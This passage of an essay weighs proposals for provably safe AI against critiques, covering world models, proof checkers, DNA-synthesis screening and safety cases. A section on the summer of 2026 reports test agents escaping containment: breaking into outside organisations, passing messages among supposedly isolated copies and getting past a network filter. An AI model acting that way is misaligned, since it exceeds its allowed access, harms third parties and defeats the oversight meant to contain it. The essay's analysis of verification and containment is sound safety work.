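The guarantee depends on the world model, however, which may not account for a wet floor, a child hidden from the sensors behind a shelf, or a person sprinting at 6 metres per second. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe under the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot takes one step a second and the model is wrong once in a million steps. Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, the guaranteed probability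 of staying safe is 97 per cent. Over a year of 250 shifts it is less than 0.1 per cent, which is too low to be useful, although the robot might well cause no accident. To guarantee 99.9 per cent for the year, the model could be wrong only once in 7 billion steps.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a more radical proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They call proof the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove something false. An untrusted AI could send a proof with each action it proposed, and a small checker would decide whether to allow the action. Processors would not run programs without proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Networks would discover the knowledge and methods, and other tools would turn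 these into ordinary code with proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend the general idea with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. But bridge engineers use theory to set safety margins and estimate risk, not to prove that a bridge will stand.

### The hard part

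Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three components only move the problem, because the developer must still convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would prefer developers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also doubts that ordinary code can compete with neural networks at the tasks networks do best. He likes formal verification and favours using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace other work on AI safety.

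Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar objection using the example of a Mars landing. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021, and it worked, but the guarantee covered only the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

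The disagreement is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to require a proof that their product is safe. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would take a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter called this a straw man because Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for machines that cannot make certain known pathogens. They do ask for that, but an example elsewhere in the same paper requires the machine to reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to health. A check against known pathogens is feasible, but nobody knows how to write one that would catch every harmful sequence.

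In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that people need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable, as the seL4 team did. He said his aim was to protect computers, cryptography and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. Another commenter accepted that a program can carry a proof that it does what its owner wants, but asked how it could carry a proof that it will never harm anything else. A series of innocent requests might trigger an unknown defect in someone else's database. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including their unknown defects.

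People are harder to describe than databases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, suggests using the programme for AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people they talk to. A reader asked how anyone would write a specification against exploiting human psychology, or a model of human psychology that is sure to include everything people might do. The method used for the robot works because human speed has a limit, and there is no obvious equivalent limit on what a person can be talked into.

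Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. The second reply is weak because an attacker needs a prediction that is accurate for one plan, while the verifier needs one that covers every plan, and accurate predictions inside a neural network don't give people a description they can check. Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model means writing them down where others can dispute them.

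### Containment in the summer of 2026

Putting a checker between an AI and the world also assumes that the AI cannot get around the checker. Developers made a similar assumption when they tested models in closed environments, and that assumption proved wrong several times in 2026.

In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test scored them. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Press Trust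 of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run.

A test environment can have defects in both its software and its settings. These environments also contained agents whose task was to find weaknesses, so the attack came from inside. Better code would not have prevented all of it, because a verified kernel enforces whatever permissions people set, including wrong ones.

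The agent that Großmann quotes gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so the agents' decisions were not independent. Developers should not count on copies of a model to restrain one another.

Three disclosures do not give a failure rate, because they leave out the tests in which containment held. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could also argue that the incidents strengthen their case, since nobody had proved anything about these environments. Some tests need only a simple specification, such as that the computers have no connection to any outside network, which an engineer can ensure by removing the cable. Agents that book flights or repair other people's code need that connection to be useful, so they require a specification that is harder to write.

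### Four positions

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that even if someone built a safe AI system, proving it safe would be impossible. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in support. Goertzel doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible, partly because a proof that relies on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This doubt is not an impossibility theorem. It also concerns the whole behaviour of a very capable system, and people have proved narrower properties of complicated systems, such as that seL4 meets its specification.

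Großmann argues that narrow guarantees do not together ensure safety in open environments, and that reliable parts can form an unreliable whole. He cites a 2025 study in which harmless answers revealed harmful information when combined, and a 2026 study in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. He wants people to keep monitoring the effects of AI systems after release instead of relying on a single certificate, and to hold those who deploy agents responsible for what the agents do.

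Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of systems above a certain level of risk to have to show that those systems are safe. They regard testing alone as insufficient but include it in a portfolio of methods, and they expect narrow successes, such as verified sensors or remote off-switches, to be useful even if the larger programme fails. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is no longer accurate, and having a simple backup ready to take over. Tegmark and Omohundro are stricter, holding that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never does something must never run a version without a proof that it won't.

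In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Some countries have long required them from the operators of nuclear plants and railways. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for safety cases, but with numerical guarantees. A safety case can use both proofs and test results as evidence. For the email assistant, a developer could support the claim "it never pays an account its owner has not approved" by verifying the interpreter and listing what the proof assumes. For "it never gives dangerous advice", the developer would have only test results and filters, and the proofs about filtering show that there are models on which every efficient input filter fails.

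A safety case is only as good as the scrutiny it gets, since the developer who writes it wants to release the product. But it gives outsiders specific claims to test. A safety case for OpenAI's July test would have had to include the claims that the agents could not communicate with one another or reach other companies' computers, and an independent tester could have tried to disprove both before the test began.
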